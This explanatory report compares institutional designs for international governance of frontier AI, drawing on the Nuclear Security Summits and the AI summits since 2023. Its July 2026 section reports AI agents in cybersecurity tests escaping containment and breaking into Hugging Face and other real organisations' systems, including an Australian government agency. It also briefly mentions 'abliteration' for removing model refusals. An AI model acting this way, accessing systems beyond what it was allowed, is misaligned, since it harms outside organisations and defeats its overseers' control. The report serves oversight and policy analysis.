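# An AI security summit, an international standards body and a global industry association: designs and precedents

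## Three kinds of institution and the problem they are meant to solve

Governments, scientists and AI companies have proposed three kinds of international institution for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A recurring AI security summit would bring heads of government together to make pledges. An international standards body would write technical rules for frontier developers, the companies and other organisations that train these models, and might check whether developers follow the rules. A global industry association would let the developers police one another. AI security here means protection against severe harm from frontier models, whether through misuse, theft or systems that act outside their developers' control.

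All of these ideas have precedents. World leaders held Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected nuclear sites. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to model an AI standards body on the industry-funded one that polices American stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

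### Why a national rule may not be enough

A government can regulate AI developers in its own country. It has much less control over a model trained by a foreign company, even though its citizens may use that model or be harmed by it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues concluded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because AI products, accidents and misuse all cross borders.

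Most countries have no leading AI developer to regulate. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to the Stanford figures in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The countries that do have leading developers expect large geopolitical gains from them, and Ho and colleagues point out that this makes those countries reluctant to regulate.

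Companies are in a similar position. A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay while its rivals keep selling. This helps explain why more than 1,200 researchers, engineers and executives, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, urged the US government to support an international framework for slowing development if safety measures fall behind (*More than 1200 AI experts call for framework*). However, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have argued for continued rapid development, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

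National law has some reach abroad. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company wishing to operate there, making compliance a condition of market access, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Both positions depend on a developer's wish to sell in the territory, so they give a government less leverage over a company that sells nothing there. They may also come too late if a model does damage before it goes on sale.

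### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own, in a test environment without direct internet access. The agents found a way out through shared software, looked for the test's answers, and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

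Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. For much of the time, the models treated real targets as part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified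 all the incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The public knew of the Hugging Face attack for five days before learning whose agents had carried it out, and the victims in the Anthropic case waited up to three months to be notified. During these delays, neither developer had yet understood what its models had done. A reporting deadline would have changed little unless another rule had required the companies to check their models' activity.

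Such a rule would belong to a common standard for containment, the measures that keep a model under test away from outside systems. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Anthropic, for its part, acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. About 400 scientists have since called for an international body to set containment standards, with frontier models initially cut off from all external networks (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)).

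Outside checks took place, but the companies set the terms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That was the week of the break-in, but OpenAI's own chronology covers nearly ten weeks, from 12 May to 19 July. Anthropic was still discussing a review by METR when it published its account.

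The Hugging Face case has a weakness as an argument for an *international* body, because the attacker and victim were both American. No US federal law required AI developers to report security incidents, but a domestic statute could have covered it all. Australia provides a better example. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the privacy consequences minor, but the delay was not minor, and it affected a government that did not supervise the developer.

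### What an international body can do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. For comparing a summit, a standards body and an industry association, a slightly different list is more useful:

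- Building consensus: bringing experts and governments to a shared view of the risks.
- Setting standards: writing down what developers must do or measure. A standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a membership rule makes it binding.
- Verifying: having someone other than the party concerned check that it keeps a commitment.
- Enforcing: attaching a cost to a breach, such as a fine, expulsion or a closed market.
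- Sharing information: passing on reports of incidents, weaknesses and threats.
- Spreading benefits: giving countries that cannot build frontier models access to them, and the training and infrastructure to use them.

Information-sharing is not a separate item in the 2023 list, but it dominated the debate after July. Four speakers with quite different interests addressed a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September: the scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All asked for some form of incident reporting or disclosure, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI went public, which supports the case for disclosure. Collecting information that is already public achieves less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation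 and Development runs an AI incident monitor, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, identified the attacker only as an autonomous agent.

Ho and colleagues group their eight functions into four model institutions.

| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research base; political pressure on experts |
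| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; IAEA; Financial Action Task Force | Slow procedures; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire frontier AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund | Spreading technology that also has dangerous uses; weak local infrastructure |
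| AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory; the ITER fusion project | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

The Governance Organization is the closest of the four models to the standards body now under discussion. Its monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centres, though the paper warns that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder. The paper suggests drawing states in by making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part, or by having members restrict imports of AI from countries without certification. None of the four models is a summit or an association run by companies, although the paper allows for industry groups to help with monitoring.

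### Summit, standards body and association

The members of a summit are states, represented by their leaders, and the host largely decides who comes. A summit produces declarations and pledges. The pressure on a government to keep its pledge is political, because its leader made the pledge in public and may have to account for it at the next meeting.

A standards body's members may be states, or a mix of officials, independent experts and companies. It writes specifications and, if its mandate allows, determines who meets them. It usually has little authority of its own and relies on those who adopt its standards to enforce them, as when countries close their airspace to flights from places that fail international aviation standards.

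An industry association is made up of companies and governed mainly by them. It writes codes of conduct, arranges for members to exchange information privately and sometimes runs peer reviews, in which experts from some members assess another. Members are bound by the agreement they signed when they joined. An association that also enforces its rules, often under a government agency's supervision, is usually called a self-regulatory organisation.

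One example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a developer must report a serious incident within seven days. The seven-day deadline is hypothetical; Australia's plan requires notice "rapidly", and the voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline.

Someone first has to decide when the seven days begin. OpenAI and Anthropic both met the deadline in July if the period begins when the company understands what has happened, but OpenAI missed it by about seven weeks if it begins when an employee first sees a model on the internet without permission. In the Australian case, OpenAI was late on either reading. Which incidents belong in a register of serious incidents also depends on how "serious" is defined. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, on the grounds that this was not a security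 incident. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public US government form, but officials processed none of them and the government's systems were not compromised.

At a summit, leaders would promise that their countries will collect and exchange such reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something close to this on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Participants in his voluntary pilot would agree on categories of incident and on what to share, much as aviation authorities study near misses (CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). The promise would not affect a developer until its government passed a law or persuaded the developer to cooperate. This is a serious limit because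 the meeting followed up a declaration of 21 September whose original signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). France has since endorsed it (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

A standards body would define an incident and specify when the reporting deadline starts to run, what a report must contain and who receives it, all of which the pledge leaves open. It could also keep the registry that the 400 scientists want and say should eventually become public. But no developer would have to report until a legislature copied the standard into law or a customer wrote it into a contract. Australia intends to have a regulator and "significant penalties", but has not published draft legislation or the thresholds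 that decide who must comply. The practical argument for a single international standard is that a developer whose agent strays into ten countries would otherwise face a different definition of an incident in each.

An industry association would put the same duty to report in its membership agreement. The report would go to the association's staff and perhaps to rival developers, who could check their own systems within days. Companies might be more frank with the association than with a regulator. A late report could bring a fine or expulsion, but these penalties would matter only if membership was worth having. Developers outside the association would have no duty to report, and neither the victim nor the public would learn anything unless the agreement provided for it.

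### Hard law, soft law and self-regulation

Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as treaties and statutes. Soft law consists of commitments without legal force, such as the joint text that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed on 9 November at the initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The text supports independent evaluation and better incident reporting, but the announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Self-regulation means that companies write their own rules, alone or together. One example is OpenAI's scheme for publishing reports on its models' misbehaviour, in which the company chooses what to report.

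A developer can be subject to several of these at once. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts a voluntary US federal process with binding duties under California law and the EU's AI Act.

A rule's legal form is a poor guide to how well it works. Many states follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members, because they think doing so is in their interest. In October, by contrast, a White House task force declared incident reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but stated no means of monitoring compliance and no penalty.

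The more informative questions about each institution concern its membership (who belongs to it), enforcement (what happens to those who do not comply) and legitimacy (by what right it makes rules for others). An answer to one tends to constrain the others. Britain, for instance, wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such groups can decide quickly, but Ho and colleagues warn that they may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Relying on the companies raises a different difficulty. Any rule-maker needs the developers of frontier models because, as Wong observed, most knowledge about the models' safety comes from them. But Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, told the Security Council that the greatest danger lay in the imbalance between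 a few companies or countries and everyone else.

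## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Between 2010 and 2016, national leaders met four times to discuss how to keep terrorists from obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb. Barack Obama proposed these Nuclear Security Summits in a speech in Prague in April 2009, where he also set the goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The summits are the main precedent for an AI security summit because governments kept many of the pledges they made there, although no treaty or penalty compelled them to.

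The summits focused on highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Producing either takes a large industrial plant, which is probably beyond any terrorist group, but designs for a crude bomb are public. The best defence is therefore to guard the material or get rid of it. Laura Holgate, who helped prepare the summits for the United States, explains this in her contribution to Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). Some of the material sat in poorly secured university reactors and civilian research centres.

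Each government decided for itself how well to protect its stocks of nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors check whether countries divert civil material to weapons, but the agency only advises on protection against theft. The IAEA (2025) still says responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely" with each state.

### How the process worked

The host chose which countries to invite. Invitations went to most countries with weapons-usable material in civil programmes and many with nuclear power stations, and the organisers made sure that every region and political bloc was represented. India, Israel and Pakistan attended, although they have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Holgate writes that a meeting of almost 200 leaders would have been too unwieldy, while a small group of like-minded countries would have had less legitimacy.

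| Summit | States attending | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | National pledges |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | Progress reports; gift baskets |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | Joint statement on strengthening implementation |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 (Russia absent) | Action plans for five existing bodies; a contact group |

The summits covered only the security of nuclear material and, later, other radioactive material. They left disarmament and the right to nuclear energy to the forums where countries had argued about them for decades.

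Senior officials known as sherpas did most of the work beforehand because the leaders had little time at the summits themselves. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, calculates that giving each delegation ten minutes to speak in 2010 would have taken more than eight hours. The sherpas had to negotiate a communiqué that every participant would accept, and this weakened the text. In 2016 the American team wanted the leaders to declare that they had a responsibility for nuclear security that they could not delegate. Negotiations reduced this to "conscious of our responsibility" in the communiqué.

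Countries could make national pledges, or "house gifts", without anyone else's agreement. The Obama administration asked each leader to bring at least one to the first summit, and together they brought more than 60. Ukraine, for instance, promised to give up enough highly enriched uranium for four bombs and had shipped out the last of it by 2012. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, told Tobey that their main value was as an "action forcing event", because leaders wanted something to show when they arrived.

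From 2012 onwards, governments also reported on what they had done since the previous summit. They rejected a common format for these reports, so the level of detail varied greatly, but nearly every participant submitted one for each summit it attended. Davenport (2024) writes in *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* that a check against public sources found that governments had reported honestly.

### Why the organisers introduced gift baskets

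A text that 53 governments must all accept can be only as strong as the least willing of them allows. A gift basket was a joint pledge by some of the countries present, and it needed only the signatories' consent. A reluctant government could not block or dilute the pledge, and had little reason to try, because the pledge placed no duty on it and left the communiqué unchanged.

The disadvantage of a gift basket is that it leaves out unwilling countries, which may be the ones whose participation matters most. The format was still popular, and 51 of the 53 participants joined at least one basket. Subjects included smuggling, the transport of nuclear material, the training of guards and the production of medical isotopes without HEU.

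Some gift baskets had better follow-up than the national pledges. Signatories to the one on nuclear smuggling had to report what they had done since the last summit, and all of them reported something specific. Its organisers published a list of the actions each country had taken. The gift basket on information security offered 13 voluntary actions, and an annex showed each country's progress on them. Davenport thinks this openness helped produce the high completion rate, though governments that volunteer for a pledge may also be the most likely to keep it.

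### One gift basket from start to finish

The most ambitious gift basket was the 2014 joint statement on strengthening nuclear security implementation. The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, the hosts of the first three summits, drafted it, according to Schneider and Jacobson (2014), in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13*. Its purpose was to turn the IAEA's voluntary guidance into something that countries would actually apply. Signatories committed themselves to:

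- subscribe to the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security;
- "meet the intent" of its more detailed recommendations, through national regulations and other measures;
- assess their own systems, periodically invite foreign experts to review them, and act on the findings;
- ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security were demonstrably competent.

Thirty-five of the 53 participants signed, including the United States, Britain, France and Israel. The other four nuclear-armed participants, China, India, Pakistan and Russia, did not. Other non-signatories included Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which kept hundreds of kilograms of HEU from its abandoned weapons programme.

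Opinions differed on how much the signatories had promised. World Nuclear News' *Continuous improvement for nuclear security* reported that the statement would make the IAEA's recommendations legally binding at the national level. But in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative*, the lawyer Jonathan Herbach (2014) pointed out that nobody would monitor compliance, so a government could decide that its existing rules already met "the intent" of the guidance. Herbach's reading fits the wording better. The promise to invite foreign reviewers was firmer, since anyone can see whether a review has taken place. Eight of the signatories had not yet ratified the main treaty on the subject, which suggests that a gift basket was easier to accept than a legal obligation.

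On 9 October 2014, the Netherlands sent the statement to the IAEA on behalf of all 35 countries. At the Netherlands' request, the agency distributed it to its members as an information circular, INFCIRC/869. This allowed countries outside the summits to join the statement, but did not make it an IAEA rule.

Few more states subscribed to INFCIRC 869. Jordan became the 36th subscriber in November 2015. The White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation (INFCIRC 869)* presented it as the first to join outside the summit process, though Jordan had taken part in the summits. China and India signed at the final summit in 2016, bringing the total to 38. Holgate reports little progress over the next two years, despite repeated American diplomacy. The prospect of another summit may have attracted more signatures than the circular did.

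### The record

Counts of the pledges differ widely. In *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), the Obama White House counted more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits, over three-quarters of which governments had carried out, and nearly 90 more in 2016. Kutchesfahani and her co-authors counted more than 935 over all four summits, between 8 and 30 for each country. They drew on progress reports as well as leaders' statements, which may explain part of the difference. They also seem to have defined pledges broadly, since their profile of Argentina includes hosting a sherpa meeting for the 2012 summit.

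Governments kept most of their promises, whichever count is used. They had fulfilled more than 80 per cent of the 2010 pledges by 2012, and Davenport concludes that by early 2018 they had completed or made progress on nearly all the pledges from the four summits. But Davenport also notes that governments tended to promise what they knew they could achieve, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that they changed their plans.

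Removing material is better evidence because it is physical and hard to reverse. The White House reported that countries had removed HEU and plutonium from more than 50 facilities, or confirmed diluting the uranium, and that the material was enough for over 150 weapons. Fourteen countries and Taiwan announced that they had eliminated all such material. Tobey counts 13 countries and Taiwan. Davenport counts nine summit participants that eliminated their HEU, including Poland and Indonesia, which finished a few months after the last summit.

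Supporters also often cite progress on a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The convention originally covered material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to storage and use within countries, creating the first legal requirements for domestic nuclear security, but the amendment needed many more ratifications to take effect. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. By mid-2018 it had 116 parties, and only six of the 53 summit participants had not joined.

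### How much would have happened anyway

Much of this work had begun before Obama took office. By the end of 2008, American programmes had helped to convert 52 research reactors to uranium unsuitable for weapons, removed nearly two tonnes of fissile material and improved security at 148 Russian sites, according to Tobey, who had helped to run the programmes under George W. Bush. More than three further tonnes were removed during the summit years, but reactor conversions fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine in the next five. Some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert, and more reactors closed altogether.

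Countries that were never invited to the summits provide a rough comparison. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that became free of highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Serbia, Austria, Jamaica, Uzbekistan and Ghana) had not taken part in the summits, so the removal programmes could evidently succeed without a leader's public pledge.

The treaty figures are more favourable to the summits. According to figures in the same report, 30 participants and 52 uninvited countries ratified the amendment after April 2010, but the uninvited countries were a much larger group. Of the participants that had not ratified by then, about five in six had done so by mid-2018, compared with fewer than half of the uninvited countries. This comparison probably overstates the summits' effect, because the organisers had invited many of the countries with nuclear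 facilities, for which the treaty mattered most.

The White House claimed only that the progress would "almost certainly not all" have happened without the summits. According to Tobey, many removals and reactor conversions were ready but stuck awaiting final approval, and an approaching summit gave officials a deadline. The meetings may also have changed attitudes to foreign expert reviews, which governments had regarded as a sign of poor security but many treated as good practice by the end. The summits thus appear to have accelerated an existing programme and widened support for it, which is a smaller achievement than the pledge totals suggest.

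### What the summits left out

About 83 per cent of the world's HEU and plutonium belonged to military programmes. In the first communiqué, governments acknowledged that they had to protect this material too. But the practical work concentrated on civil stocks, and the amended convention excludes military ones. Governments with nuclear weapons were unwilling to reveal how they guarded them.

The summits did not produce a common standard either. The amended convention requires countries to have national rules for nuclear security but does not specify how secure the material should be. Belgium moved to post armed guards at its nuclear sites, some of which held HEU, only after the Paris attacks of November 2015. By then its leaders had attended three summits. Before the 2014 summit, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, observed that there was still no global system for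 tracking and securing all weapons-usable material.

Selective invitations caused resentment. Rafael Grossi, then a senior IAEA official, said in 2016 that uninvited delegations objected to receiving "instructions from a club of 53 nations". The participants had 11 gift baskets circulated at the IAEA so that other countries could join, but by mid-2021 ten of them had attracted only one to three new countries each, mostly other summit participants. Some baskets covered specialised topics, but others, such as those on detecting smuggled material, would have been useful almost anywhere.

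Russia, which holds more nuclear material than any other country, stayed away from the last summit. It complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered in the IAEA's work, and it considered the agenda exhausted. Its relations with the United States had also collapsed after it used force in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. Tobey adds that the summits had become closely identified with Obama, that his popularity had drawn leaders to the first one, and that his poor relationship with Vladimir Putin may have contributed to Russia's absence.

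### After the leaders stopped meeting

The organisers always meant the summits to end, and by 2016 the participants were tired of them. Belgium's sherpa had prepared a different leader for each of the four meetings. The final summit therefore handed the work to five existing bodies, with an action plan for each: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships, one against nuclear terrorism and one against weapons of mass destruction. Forty countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, open to any country, where the former sherpas could keep meeting.

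Interpol has helped countries improve their ability to counter nuclear smuggling, but the UN plan has achieved relatively little. The United States tried to continue the custom of house gifts at the IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security, but few countries followed. Holgate found in 2018 that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

Holgate does not blame this on the IAEA's much larger membership, because the countries that repeated the old arguments about money, military material and disarmament at the 2016 ministerial conference were mostly those that had been most active in the summits. Without an audience of leaders and a deadline, they went back to their usual positions. Countries at the 2024 conference failed to agree on a ministerial declaration, as the European Union (2024) acknowledged.

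### Which conditions an AI security summit would share

A deadline and an audience would work for AI too. Leaders already use the AI summits, which began in 2023, as a "hook" for announcements, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Gift baskets should also work well for AI, since they require only that some governments are willing to go further than others. Wong's pilot for sharing incident reports, open to interested countries, closely resembles a gift basket.

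Nuclear security and AI differ more in what a country or company gives up by acting alone. Tobey argues that the summits had an unusual advantage over talks on arms control, trade or carbon emissions, because a country that guarded its uranium better became somewhat safer even if no other country did, and it gave up nothing important by going first. Some AI measures share this advantage. A developer that protects its models from theft, or keeps them contained during tests, reduces its own risks whatever its rivals do. Delaying a release or limiting a model's capabilities is closer to arms control, because going first can put a developer at a disadvantage. Incident reporting falls in between, since it warns others but embarrasses the company that reports. An AI summit that copied the nuclear format would do best to begin with theft prevention and containment.

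Nuclear material is also much easier to account for than AI models. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a government without an enrichment plant cannot easily replace what it has shipped out. Deleting a model from one data centre does not prove that no copies exist elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records both this objection and the worry that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. AI may change a great deal in the two years between summits. AI pledges would therefore mostly concern conduct, such as passing a law, admitting outside testers or reporting incidents. They would resemble the promise to "meet the intent" of IAEA guidance more than Ukraine's promise to ship out its uranium.

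Finally, the leaders at the nuclear summits could usually deliver what they promised because their governments owned much of the material or licensed the companies that held it. Few governments have such authority over a frontier developer. Global News' *King Charles to discuss AI with company executives as threat fears mount* notes that even Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. A government can acquire the authority by legislating, as Australia intends to, but legislating takes longer than approving a shipment of uranium.

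The governments of the countries where developers are based have more power. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to two of its newest models after the United States imposed export controls on them, according to *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* in The Indian Express. This makes the guest list more important than it was for nuclear security. The United States hosted the first nuclear summit, and Russia and China attended. The September 2026 call for control of frontier models started without the United States or China, and Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown in AI development the week before.

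## The AI summits since 2023 and the design of a security summit

Britain hosted the first intergovernmental AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted others since. The first focused on the dangers of frontier models, but each host chose its own emphasis, and by February 2025 the programme had expanded to jobs, culture, energy and investment. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems, which made security urgent again, and governments called extra meetings to discuss it. A security summit would partly return to the original idea, and the earlier summits offer some evidence on how to organise one.

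### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Britain invited the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park. On the first day, ministers from all of them signed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing. The summit also led to a scientific report on the risks, written under an international panel of experts.

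Bletchley deliberately concentrated on advanced capabilities and extreme risks because, as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* points out, the United Nations, the G20 and others were already working on the wider social effects of AI and on sharing its benefits. The organisers also wanted companies to present their safety plans there and improve them.

Britain and South Korea organised the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They kept the guest list and the format of one day for ministers and a separate session for leaders, who this time met online. The main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies.

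France took a different approach when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants from more than 100 countries attended, according to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The programme had separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture. The statement's signatories called for AI that was open, inclusive and ethical, and for governments to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The summit also set up an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI uses. Science|Business reported that France announced €109 billion of investment in infrastructure at the summit.

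The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, and Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* counted 61. China, France and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not, for different reasons. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the declaration was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

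India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organisers arranged the programme around people, planet and progress, and safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. Switzerland is due to host the 2027 summit in Geneva.

The wider agenda was sensible, because a meeting confined to the risks of frontier models gives countries without a frontier developer little to do. Those countries have more to gain from discussing access, skills and local languages. But the change also meant that the deadline for the companies' Seoul promises fell at a summit mainly about other topics.

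### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments provide the best test of the series because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit, about nine months later. In its framework, each company was to explain:

- how it would assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
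- at what thresholds it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it could reduce that risk;
- how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- what it would do if a model reached one.

In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also promised to assign responsibility for the framework within their companies and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

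Each company set its own thresholds, although it was supposed to consult others, including its home government where appropriate. It could withhold information if releasing it would increase the risks, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of releasing it. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

By one tracker's count, six of the sixteen companies had kept the promise in full by the deadline, four had kept it partly and six had not kept it. This is a poor result compared with the Nuclear Security Summits, where governments kept most of their pledges. Many of those pledges were easy to keep, but so was the companies' voluntary promise to publish a document, which required no legislation, foreign partner or new technology.

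The deadline may still have done some good. Velasco and her co-authors, writing shortly before the Paris summit, believe the meetings strengthened companies' safety teams and led managers to give safety higher priority. Some of them had good reason to think well of the summits, because Henry de Zoete had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and helped negotiate the Seoul outcome, and two others worked for Google DeepMind. Their explanation is still plausible, since an employee who wants a safety policy can make more progress when the chief executive has publicly promised one. But several companies missed the deadline without obvious consequences.

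The promise has lasted better as a model for legislation than as a voluntary pledge. According to Velasco and colleagues, the commitments provided a basis for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California has since gone further by requiring large frontier developers by law to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it, or that it covers the right risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks well before 2026, but their agents still got into other organisations' systems during tests. The count of six, four and six is a useful measure of whether companies wrote down their plans, but it is weak evidence of how safe their models are.

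### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives, researchers and others, some in Paris and some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the meeting followed up discussions between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. It ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

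The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments, researchers and developers jointly undertook to:

- establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control;
- publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and put them in a public repository;
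- improve the reporting of serious incidents, agree on how to classify them, and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent experts, to be able to shut down models under their control, and to work towards a governance structure with independent oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognised, in weaker language, that laws needed to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

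The promise about shutdowns is the most clearly relevant to the incidents of July, because it applies during training and internal use as well as after release. However, a means of shutting a model down is useful only if someone notices that the model has escaped, and the Call is less firm about detection. Developers only recognised the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time.

Other promises leave the companies plenty of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already admits outside testers on its own terms could reasonably claim that it doesn't need to change anything. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country whose authorities have not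 done so.

On open-weight models, the developers who signed acknowledged a problem but did not promise a specific remedy. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the importance of dealing with it without losing the benefits of open models.

The Call has no timetable and no sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it does not set shared limits on risk either, and the French safety organisation CeSIA said that it lacked teeth. The missing timetable may be the more serious weakness for a voluntary agreement. In February 2025, anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time, but the Call's signatories never said when they would create the public repository, so nobody can say that it is late. They cited the Seoul commitments as a basis for cooperation but left out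 the most demanding one, to abandon a model if its developer could not make the risk tolerable.

The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to combine company commitments on a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models, although the Seoul commitments had done something very similar two years earlier. The more obvious difference from Seoul was that heads of government and chief executives signed the same text in 2026.

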